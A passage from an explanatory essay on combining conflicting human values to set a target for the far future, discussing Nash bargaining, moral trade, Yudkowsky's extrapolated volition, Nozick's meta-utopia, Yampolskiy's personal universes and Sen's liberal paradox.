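But a lottery rules out compromises. If a fourth future were worth 0.9 to all three groups, it would have no chance of winning, because it is nobody's favourite. A lottery also gives dangerous minorities a chance of getting their way. If 1% of people wanted humanity to die out, there would be a 1% chance of extinction.

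*Dividing resources* lets each group pursue its own ideal with part of what is available. Suppose each of the three groups cares only about its own share, and having everything is worth 1. A lottery that gives each group a one-in-three chance of getting everything has an expected value of 1/3 for each. If value is linear in resources, meaning that twice as much is twice as good, an equal split is also worth 1/3 to each. If value grows with the square root of resources, an equal split is worth √(1/3), or about 0.577, compared with 1/3 for the lottery. So groups whose needs are easier to satisfy have a strong reason to divide, while groups with linear values are indifferent.

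Division works well only when groups don't much care what the others do with their shares, so it gives up Arrow's first condition. Someone must also decide how big the shares should be, and they needn't be equal. The mathematician John Nash proposed that groups in this kind of bargain choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. Each group's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus its *fallback*, which is what it would get without one.

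Doubling the numbers on one group's scale doubles every product, so it doesn't change which agreement wins. Nash's rule therefore uses strengths of preference without comparing them between people. It violates Arrow's fifth condition, because the choice between two agreements can depend on how people feel about the fallback.

Suppose group 1 has linear values, the other two have square-root values, and all of them get nothing if they fail to agree. The product is largest when group 1 gets half the resources and the others get a quarter each. All three then have a value of 0.5, which is better than the lottery's 1/3. An equal split would give groups 2 and 3 a higher value, 0.577, but would give group 1 only 1/3.

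### Trade between value systems

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that differences like these could let people with many different value systems get most of what they want through trade. A collector who loves Roman coins that show Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with only a small share of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have the money. Similarly, one group might want a happy civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe, while another wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the billions of other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

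Such exchanges are a form of *moral trade*, in which people with different moral views make a deal that each thinks improves the world. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. Paul could become a vegetarian in return for Greg's donations to charities that fight poverty. Groups in the far future could also trade because they differ in which places they want, how patient they are, or how much risk they accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make trading easier by finding good deals and creating unbreakable contracts.

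Groups can also share the same resources. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, and each group's value is linear in resources, splitting the resources in half gives each group 0.5 of the value of its ideal. If they instead build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each group thinks it is 90% as good as its own ideal, both get 0.9.

This is less likely when two groups have linear values and very specific ideas about the best use of resources. Each group then wants every galaxy for its own purpose, and any mixture is a poor version of both ideals. Similar views may even make trade harder. Two people who value the worship of different gods may find less to exchange with each other than either would with an environmentalist.

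A group with linear values may therefore end up with little more than the share it started with. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that people with the right altruistic values are about ten times as common among those with roughly linear values as among people in general. If one person in a thousand had such values, they would make up about one in a hundred of those competing for distant galaxies. This advantage could shrink as other people became rich enough to want galaxies too.

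Threats could ruin all of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. If Bob thinks suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, using just 1% of all resources to carry out threats would, in his view, outweigh the good done with the other 99%. Unbreakable contracts might make the problem worse, since Alice could use one to commit herself to the threat. Laws against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept them or that they would last.

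Concentrated power is another danger. If only a few people control the future, it may be that none of them holds the best values, and people with nothing to offer can't trade with them. Majority rule can cause a similar loss if most people ban something that matters enormously to a few. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best goods money can buy.

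Finally, some groups may feel harmed by what others do with their shares. Suppose each of the three groups has linear values but loses *h* units of value for each unit of resources that the others use. An equal split is then worth 1/3 − (2/3)*h* to each group. If *h* is 0.2, the split is worth 0.2 to each. If *h* is above 0.5, every group would prefer an empty universe to an equal split. With square-root values, they would prefer it when *h* is above about 0.87. Trade can still help if the groups agree to avoid the uses that others hate most, but a group that objects to nearly everything the others do will be very hard to satisfy.

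MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future, but only under the right conditions. Trade seems best suited to sharing the future among people who want different things and can leave each other alone.

### What happens if nobody agrees?

As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the result of a bargain depends heavily on what would happen without one. Suppose two groups with linear values are dividing resources worth 1. If both would get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule gives them half each. Now suppose that without an agreement they would fight, which would leave group 1 with 0.6 and group 2 with 0.1 and destroy the remaining 0.3. Nash's rule then gives each group what it would have had after fighting plus half of the 0.3 saved, so group 1 gets 0.75 and group 2 gets 0.25.

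This gives each group a reason to make the other's fallback worse. Suppose again that both groups would get nothing if the talks fail, but now group 1 can commit to hurting group 2 in that case, which lowers group 2's fallback to −0.4. Nash's rule then gives group 1 a share of 0.7, even though group 1 never carries out its threat. Cederborg's objection to bargaining over extrapolated wishes, described earlier, concerns an extreme case of this.

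The best time to bargain is also unclear. If people bargained today, those whose personal wants are strong but easily satisfied, like the selfish spender described earlier, might happily give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once they were rich, only more galaxies would tempt them, and a deal would be much harder to reach. But a deal made today would fix people's shares before they had thought much about what they wanted.

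The worst fallback is extinction, which might follow if rival powers failed to agree on how to control some very dangerous technology. Nash's rule then favors whoever minds extinction least. Suppose that three groups with linear values are dividing all resources. Two of them think extinction is as bad as getting nothing, while the third thinks it is as good as getting 0.4 of the resources. An agreement creates a total gain of 0.6, which the rule divides equally, so the first two groups get 0.2 each and the third gets 0.6. If all three valued extinction at 0.4, there would be no division that all of them preferred to extinction.

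People may therefore pretend not to care about survival, and even those who do care have a reason to take risks. Suppose that all three groups value extinction at 0 and are about to agree on a third of the resources each. One of them could hold out for 0.36. If the others will either give in or let the talks collapse, leading to extinction, holding out is worth trying as long as the chance of collapse is below about 7%. So a group could rationally accept a 7% risk of extinction to gain less than 3% of the resources, while the other two would face the same risk and get less.

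One better fallback is an equal share for everyone. The groups could agree in advance to use it if talks fail, and then trade from there. Holding out would no longer endanger anyone, and no group would have to accept a deal it thought worse than an equal share. But the groups would have to negotiate this change while the old fallback still applied, and a group that expects to win a fight has little reason to agree. The groups are most likely to agree while nobody knows who would win.

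A group that sincerely believes extinction is better than most futures may be easier to deal with than one that only pretends to. If the sincere group mainly cares about suffering, the others could promise to prevent the worst kinds, which might take only a small part of their resources. The group might then prefer survival, and the others would no longer have to offer it a larger share.

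## Could individual volition set the target instead?

People have to vote, bargain or trade over the future only because they want different things from it. A target based on individual volition, which is what one person wants once their mistakes are set aside, might avoid much of this trouble. This could mean that one person's volition steers everyone's future, which would make that person a ruler, or that each person's volition steers only their own part of it, so that nobody rules anyone else.

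### One person steering for everyone

If the future follows Ann's wishes alone, nobody needs a rule for combining different people's preferences. Her ranking of futures meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. It also gives people a single aim that they could pursue for centuries without renegotiating. And if Ann is kind, and would be kinder and wiser after long reflection, her target might be good for everyone.

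One person's preferences can also be circular or have gaps, so this advantage is smaller than it looks, but real. Still, Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the people who build a superintelligence shouldn't make it serve their own wishes.

One objection to letting programmers set the target is that they would be hijacking humanity's destiny. Their job doesn't entitle them to more say than anyone else. Yudkowsky tests claims to special treatment by deleting the adviser's name from any advice about what the AI should do. His example is Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world, and whose advice has no content once his name is removed. The test works well against favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a single ruler altogether, because "obey the kindest person alive" would pass.

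The other reason is that people would have a motive to fight over who builds the AI. Yudkowsky asks what he would say to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and were afraid of making a terrible mistake. Neither side would want the other to rely on its present beliefs. They couldn't persuade each other to build an AI that served only one side, but they might agree to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world.

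Suppose two rival projects are equally likely to finish first. Each values its own target at 1, its rival's at 0 and a shared target at 0.8. Racing carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe, which both value at 0, and taking their time carries a 10% risk. If they race and the winner imposes its own target, each project can expect 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If they adopt the shared target and take their time, each can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But a project that was sure to win without hurrying could expect 0.9 from its own target, so the argument for sharing a target is least persuasive to a project that is far ahead. Yudkowsky also leaves out builders who want to take over the world, and he doesn't know whether even cautious builders would still have something to fight over.

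He admits that the builders will have great influence whatever they do, because they choose how to define volition. They can still avoid searching for a result that suits them. He would allow them about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing one ruler from eight billion people takes about 33 bits.

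### How different would one good person's target be?

Ann's extrapolated volition might not differ much from humanity's. The extrapolation would already reflect other people's influence on her, and if she means well, she also cares what they want. Both targets would probably include human survival and an end to most diseases. They would differ where well-meaning people disagree, like the missionary and the atheist in the earlier example. Ann would settle all those questions her own way, and nobody could overrule her.

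One of Yudkowsky's readers, Samantha Atkins, asked whether a rare individual might have a much better vision, which most people would come to share once they were wise enough. He replied that the extrapolation is supposed to predict exactly what people would want once they were wiser. If we doubt that we are good enough to choose, we can extrapolate everyone instead of handing the world to our "best" people, who may not be good enough either. He also dislikes giving wiser people more weight, because programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy.

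Including more people helps only if most of them are likely to be right. Suppose each person, after reflection, has an 80% chance of favouring the better of two futures, and their errors are independent. A majority of eleven people would then choose correctly about 99% of the time. If each had only a 40% chance, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than one person choosing alone.

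Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously. The selfish 80% in his earlier example might also vote to exclude everyone else from later decisions. In that case, a kind person's volition would be a much better target than humanity's. But to choose that person's volition, someone would have to know beforehand that most people would turn out badly and that the chosen person wouldn't. As we saw with dictators, the people most likely to seize the power to set the target are also unusually likely to be cruel.

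### Communities that anyone can leave

Robert Nozick's meta-utopia, the world of many communities described earlier, is the best-known version of the proposal that people should steer only their own part of the future. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and a few dozen others, and finds it unbelievable that one society could be best for all of them.

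He begins with a thought experiment in which you create a world and its people by imagining them. Those people have the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can leave for one of their own. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. You can't remain absolute monarch of your world, because your subjects would prefer the same world without you. The people in a world won't give you more than your presence is worth to them, but people in different worlds will compete to have you until you get roughly that much.

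Nozick has to forbid you from imagining people who want nothing more than to be your slaves, because they would never leave. He also has to forbid giving people a past that you know will produce that want.

The nearest real-world equivalent is meta-utopia, where communities choose whom to admit. Nozick lists four differences from the thought experiment. We can't create the neighbours we want. Communities affect each other, so they need defences and a way to settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The framework therefore needs an authority that can stop attacks and protect the right to leave.

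The communities themselves don't have to be free. They can ban books or insist on equal sharing. Nozick thinks a nation must exempt anyone who objects, but a small community needn't, because its members, unlike a nation's, can't avoid meeting people who break its rules.

He also thinks this is the best way to search for a good society. A designer would have to understand every human desire and relationship beforehand, whereas a *filter* only requires people to try many ways of living and abandon the ones they don't like. People can learn from the failures and return to an old idea when conditions change. Filtering would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everyone.

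### A universe for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) goes further and proposes giving everyone a whole simulated universe. Yampolskiy divides the problem of making AI serve humanity's values into three parts: learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes the learning problem is solved, and his proposal makes merging unnecessary. A superintelligence would continually adjust each universe to suit its owner, who could live there as software or keep a biological body that robots looked after.

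The owner could be a king or a slave, seek out danger, and undo actions they regretted. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if they forgot they were in a simulation. People could visit each other's universes, and those who agreed on a set of values could share one, as long as each could leave.

Besides good simulations, this requires another superintelligence to run the physical world that contains the computers, allocate resources, and stop anyone who wants to sabotage other people's universes. Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that if the AI in charge of one universe fails, only that universe is damaged. But all the universes depend on the same outer system, whose failure could destroy them all at once.

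He claims that his proposal is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values served less well. This overlooks people who care about the physical world. Someone who wants a real forest to survive, or wants their actual daughter to visit, doesn't want other people's values served less well, but a perfect simulation wouldn't give them what they want.

### A one-way hatch

Yudkowsky thinks individual volition could be a good final outcome but a bad starting point. A collective procedure can decide to let people govern their own lives. If everyone starts out separate, there is no procedure for changing the rules about how their parts interact, so the designers' mistakes become permanent. He calls this a one-way hatch, and says he would start with individual volition if the switch were possible only in the other direction.

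Another reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with letting a majority coerce people who only wanted power over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that someone who won't impose their wishes on others should also hesitate to impose libertarianism on humanity. This reply isn't entirely convincing, because a rule that leaves people alone imposes much less than one that lets a majority decide. Yudkowsky concedes that his own approach is wrong if libertarianism is correct, but he isn't sure that it is.

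Separate individuals could still change the rules if they all agreed, but this becomes almost impossible in a large group. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 99% chance of accepting a change, the chance that all of them do is about 0.004%. Collective decisions can also become irreversible, since a majority that excludes a minority never has to let it back in. The hatch argument therefore supports starting with whatever arrangement is easiest to revise. That may be a collective procedure that protects minorities from the beginning, although Yudkowsky doesn't trust himself to list the protections.

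### Children, cruelty and unequal shares

A right to leave a community is of little use to people who don't know about the alternatives. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the possibility that parents in isolated communities could neglect their children's education so badly that the children know nothing about other ways of life and are unprepared to live outside. Nozick bans inventing willing slaves, which suggests that parents shouldn't be allowed to raise children to be willing slaves either. But all parents shape what their children want, so someone besides the parents must help decide how much every child has to learn about the alternatives.

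Infants are a problem for any system that follows each individual's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult, and that the expectation that it will become one comes from its genes and parents. Extrapolating the infant's own mind might produce a kind of super-infant, enormously capable but never recognisably human. He suspects that most people would want to prevent this, but admits that a later civilisation might think they had no right to.

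Cruelty is a problem for private universes. Yampolskiy would let owners be malevolent in theirs, and suggests that the other inhabitants could be *philosophical zombies*, which behave exactly like people but don't experience anything. An owner could then be a tyrant without hurting anyone. But nobody knows how to check that a convincing character feels nothing. If an owner tortures a million characters and each has a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of victims is 10,000.

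If the characters are certainly zombies, people who want love and friendship won't really get them, even if they never find out. To get them, people would have to share a universe with someone who has wishes of their own and can leave. If the characters might be conscious, someone other than the owner has to limit what the owner can do to them.

People would also start with very different shares. In Nozick's model, a person who needs more care than their presence is worth to others may find that no community will take them. Communities can agree to share equally, but if one member produces 100 and nine others produce 10 each, everyone gets 19. The most productive member then has a strong reason to leave, and the arrangement lasts only if that member believes in it. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, adds that existing states own the vast majority of land, which leaves people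 who want to found a new kind of society with nowhere to do it.

Private universes need computing power, and giving every mind an equal share would encourage people to copy themselves. Yampolskiy suggests that copies of someone from different points in their life could each have their own simulation. With equal shares in a world of eight billion people, someone who made eight billion copies of themselves would control about half of the computing power. A rule could instead make the copies live on the original person's share. But if the same rule applied to children, a child with 999 siblings would start with a thousandth of what an only child gets.

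### When rights conflict with what everyone prefers

People often care about how others live, even when it doesn't affect them. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that you should be free to have pink walls even if most people would prefer them white. Sen showed that even a very weak version of this freedom can conflict with a preference that everybody shares.

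His example concerns two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to. Suppose each man has the right to decide about his own reading:

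1. Between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the choice is Lewd's. He would rather read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. Between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the choice is Prude's. He would rather not, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so if society respects unanimous preferences, it must rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

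These three rankings form a circle. Whatever society chooses, it either overrides one man's right or picks something that both men like less than an available alternative. Sen proved that any method that gives at least two people at least one such right each will have this problem for some set of preferences. A 2009 presentation, also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, includes a version in which the rights work in only one direction. For example, Lewd may read the book if he wants to, but has no right to refuse to read it.

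The problem also arises under other accounts of freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) finds a version of it in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a similar result for people who understand and describe the same events differently.

The two men could agree that Prude will read the book instead of Lewd, a trade like the earlier one between Greg and Paul. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, which is what happens if they simply exercise their rights. But once Prude had the book, he would prefer not to read it, so somebody would have to watch him to make sure he did.

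Or society could ignore what people want for each other and count only what they want for themselves. Lewd would then read the book and Prude wouldn't have to, which is probably the best answer in their case. Nozick similarly thinks that people made miserable by others' nonconformity haven't had their rights violated. But Econlib observes that such "nosiness", as Sen calls it, is common in a free society, and some of it is morality. The wish that nobody should torture conscious beings in a private universe is also a wish about how other people live. Anyone who wants to ignore Prude but listen to the opponents of torture needs a theory of who can be harmed, and a person's own volition may not provide one.

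### What people can't choose separately

Many features of the future are *divisible*, meaning that different people can have different results, as when Lewd reads a book and Prude doesn't. Religion, work, family life and whether to live as software are all divisible. Other features are *indivisible*, because everyone gets the same result. If Ann wants humanity to survive and Bob wants it to die out, they can't both get their wish. A private universe doesn't help, because the computers running it have to survive too.

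Some risks also can't be confined to the community that takes them. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, each with a future worth 1 to its members. Each can run an experiment that would make its own future 0.1% better but has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone on Earth. For any one community, the experiment looks worthwhile whatever the others do, because 1.001 × 0.9999 is slightly more than 1. If they all run it, the chance of extinction is about 9.5%, and the expected value of each community's future falls to about 0.91. All of them would be better off under a ban, but none has a reason to stop alone. Nozick's filter doesn't help, because it depends on other communities surviving to learn from a failure.

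Communities also need common rules for dividing resources, because nobody can decide what to do with their part until there is some agreement about which part is theirs. People also can't decide separately which minds are entitled to a share, or whether copies count.

Konya and colleagues reasonably suggest using the will of all humanity to guide systems that affect everyone, and only the will of the people affected to guide local ones, such as a town government. But who is affected depends on technology. For example, a private laboratory is no longer a local matter once it can make a plague. Settling distant stars could let separate groups decide more of the future for themselves, unless people also invent weapons that can destroy distant civilisations.

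In the four-future example, the difference between extinction and survival is indivisible. The difference between mediocre survival and flourishing is partly divisible, because some communities could flourish while others did not. Separate choices could therefore help make survival better (action B), but could do very little to make extinction less likely (action A).

### A collective floor with individual choice above it

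These limits suggest a mixed arrangement. Collective decisions would set minimum rules for survival, shared risks, protection from violence, the right to leave and the division of resources. Individuals and communities would choose everything else. Nozick came to a similar view in his later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes him as saying that a society should enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference.

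A floor, like Yudkowsky's vetoes, is easier to agree on than a complete target, but people will still disagree about what it should contain. Someone who thinks eating meat is murder will want the floor to forbid it, as it forbids other murders. Every such addition leaves less room for individual choice and raises the aggregation problems again.

Ramsahoye wants stronger minimum protections than Nozick does. They would include rights to enter other communities as well as to leave one's own, a way to found new ones, and limits on cultures that try to take over the rest. A right to leave is of little use if no other community will take you, and entry rights solve that problem. But they can destroy the community people wanted to join. If a democratic village of 1,000 people has to admit anyone who asks, 1,001 newcomers can outvote the residents and change everything about it.

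Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of Ramsahoye's article, describes a related problem. A community can protect its way of life by closing its borders and filtering what its members see, but then its members can't leave or learn that they might be wrong. If all communities stay open, one very persuasive culture could absorb the others. Aggarwal thinks that a safe middle ground exists only if communities can block hostile influence without blocking everything else, and that nobody yet knows whether they can.

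Ramsahoye makes an alarming proposal for the worst case, where some cultures become better at spreading their values than others are at resisting them. He thinks the system must then exclude the expansionist cultures, or even eliminate them. Nozick distinguishes *imperialistic* utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community, from *missionary* utopians, who would only try to persuade them, and his framework has room for missionaries. An authority with the power to eliminate cultures might ignore this distinction, particularly if the missionaries criticised the authority.

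Enforcement is dangerous even without such powers. To make sure nobody is building a plague or torturing conscious characters, someone must be able to look inside every laboratory and private universe. An authority that can do this could become the permanent dictatorship the arrangement is supposed to prevent. A shorter list of prohibitions would need less surveillance, but each item left off is something people could do to others in private.

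Some people will think even a well-enforced floor is too low. Ramsahoye worries about "perpetual pluralism", in which every community is decent but nothing ever leads them to improve. Anyone who thinks the best futures are thousands of times better than decent ones would see this as losing nearly all the value the future could have had. Preventing it would mean pressing people to give up lives they are content with, and somebody would have to decide which lives were better.
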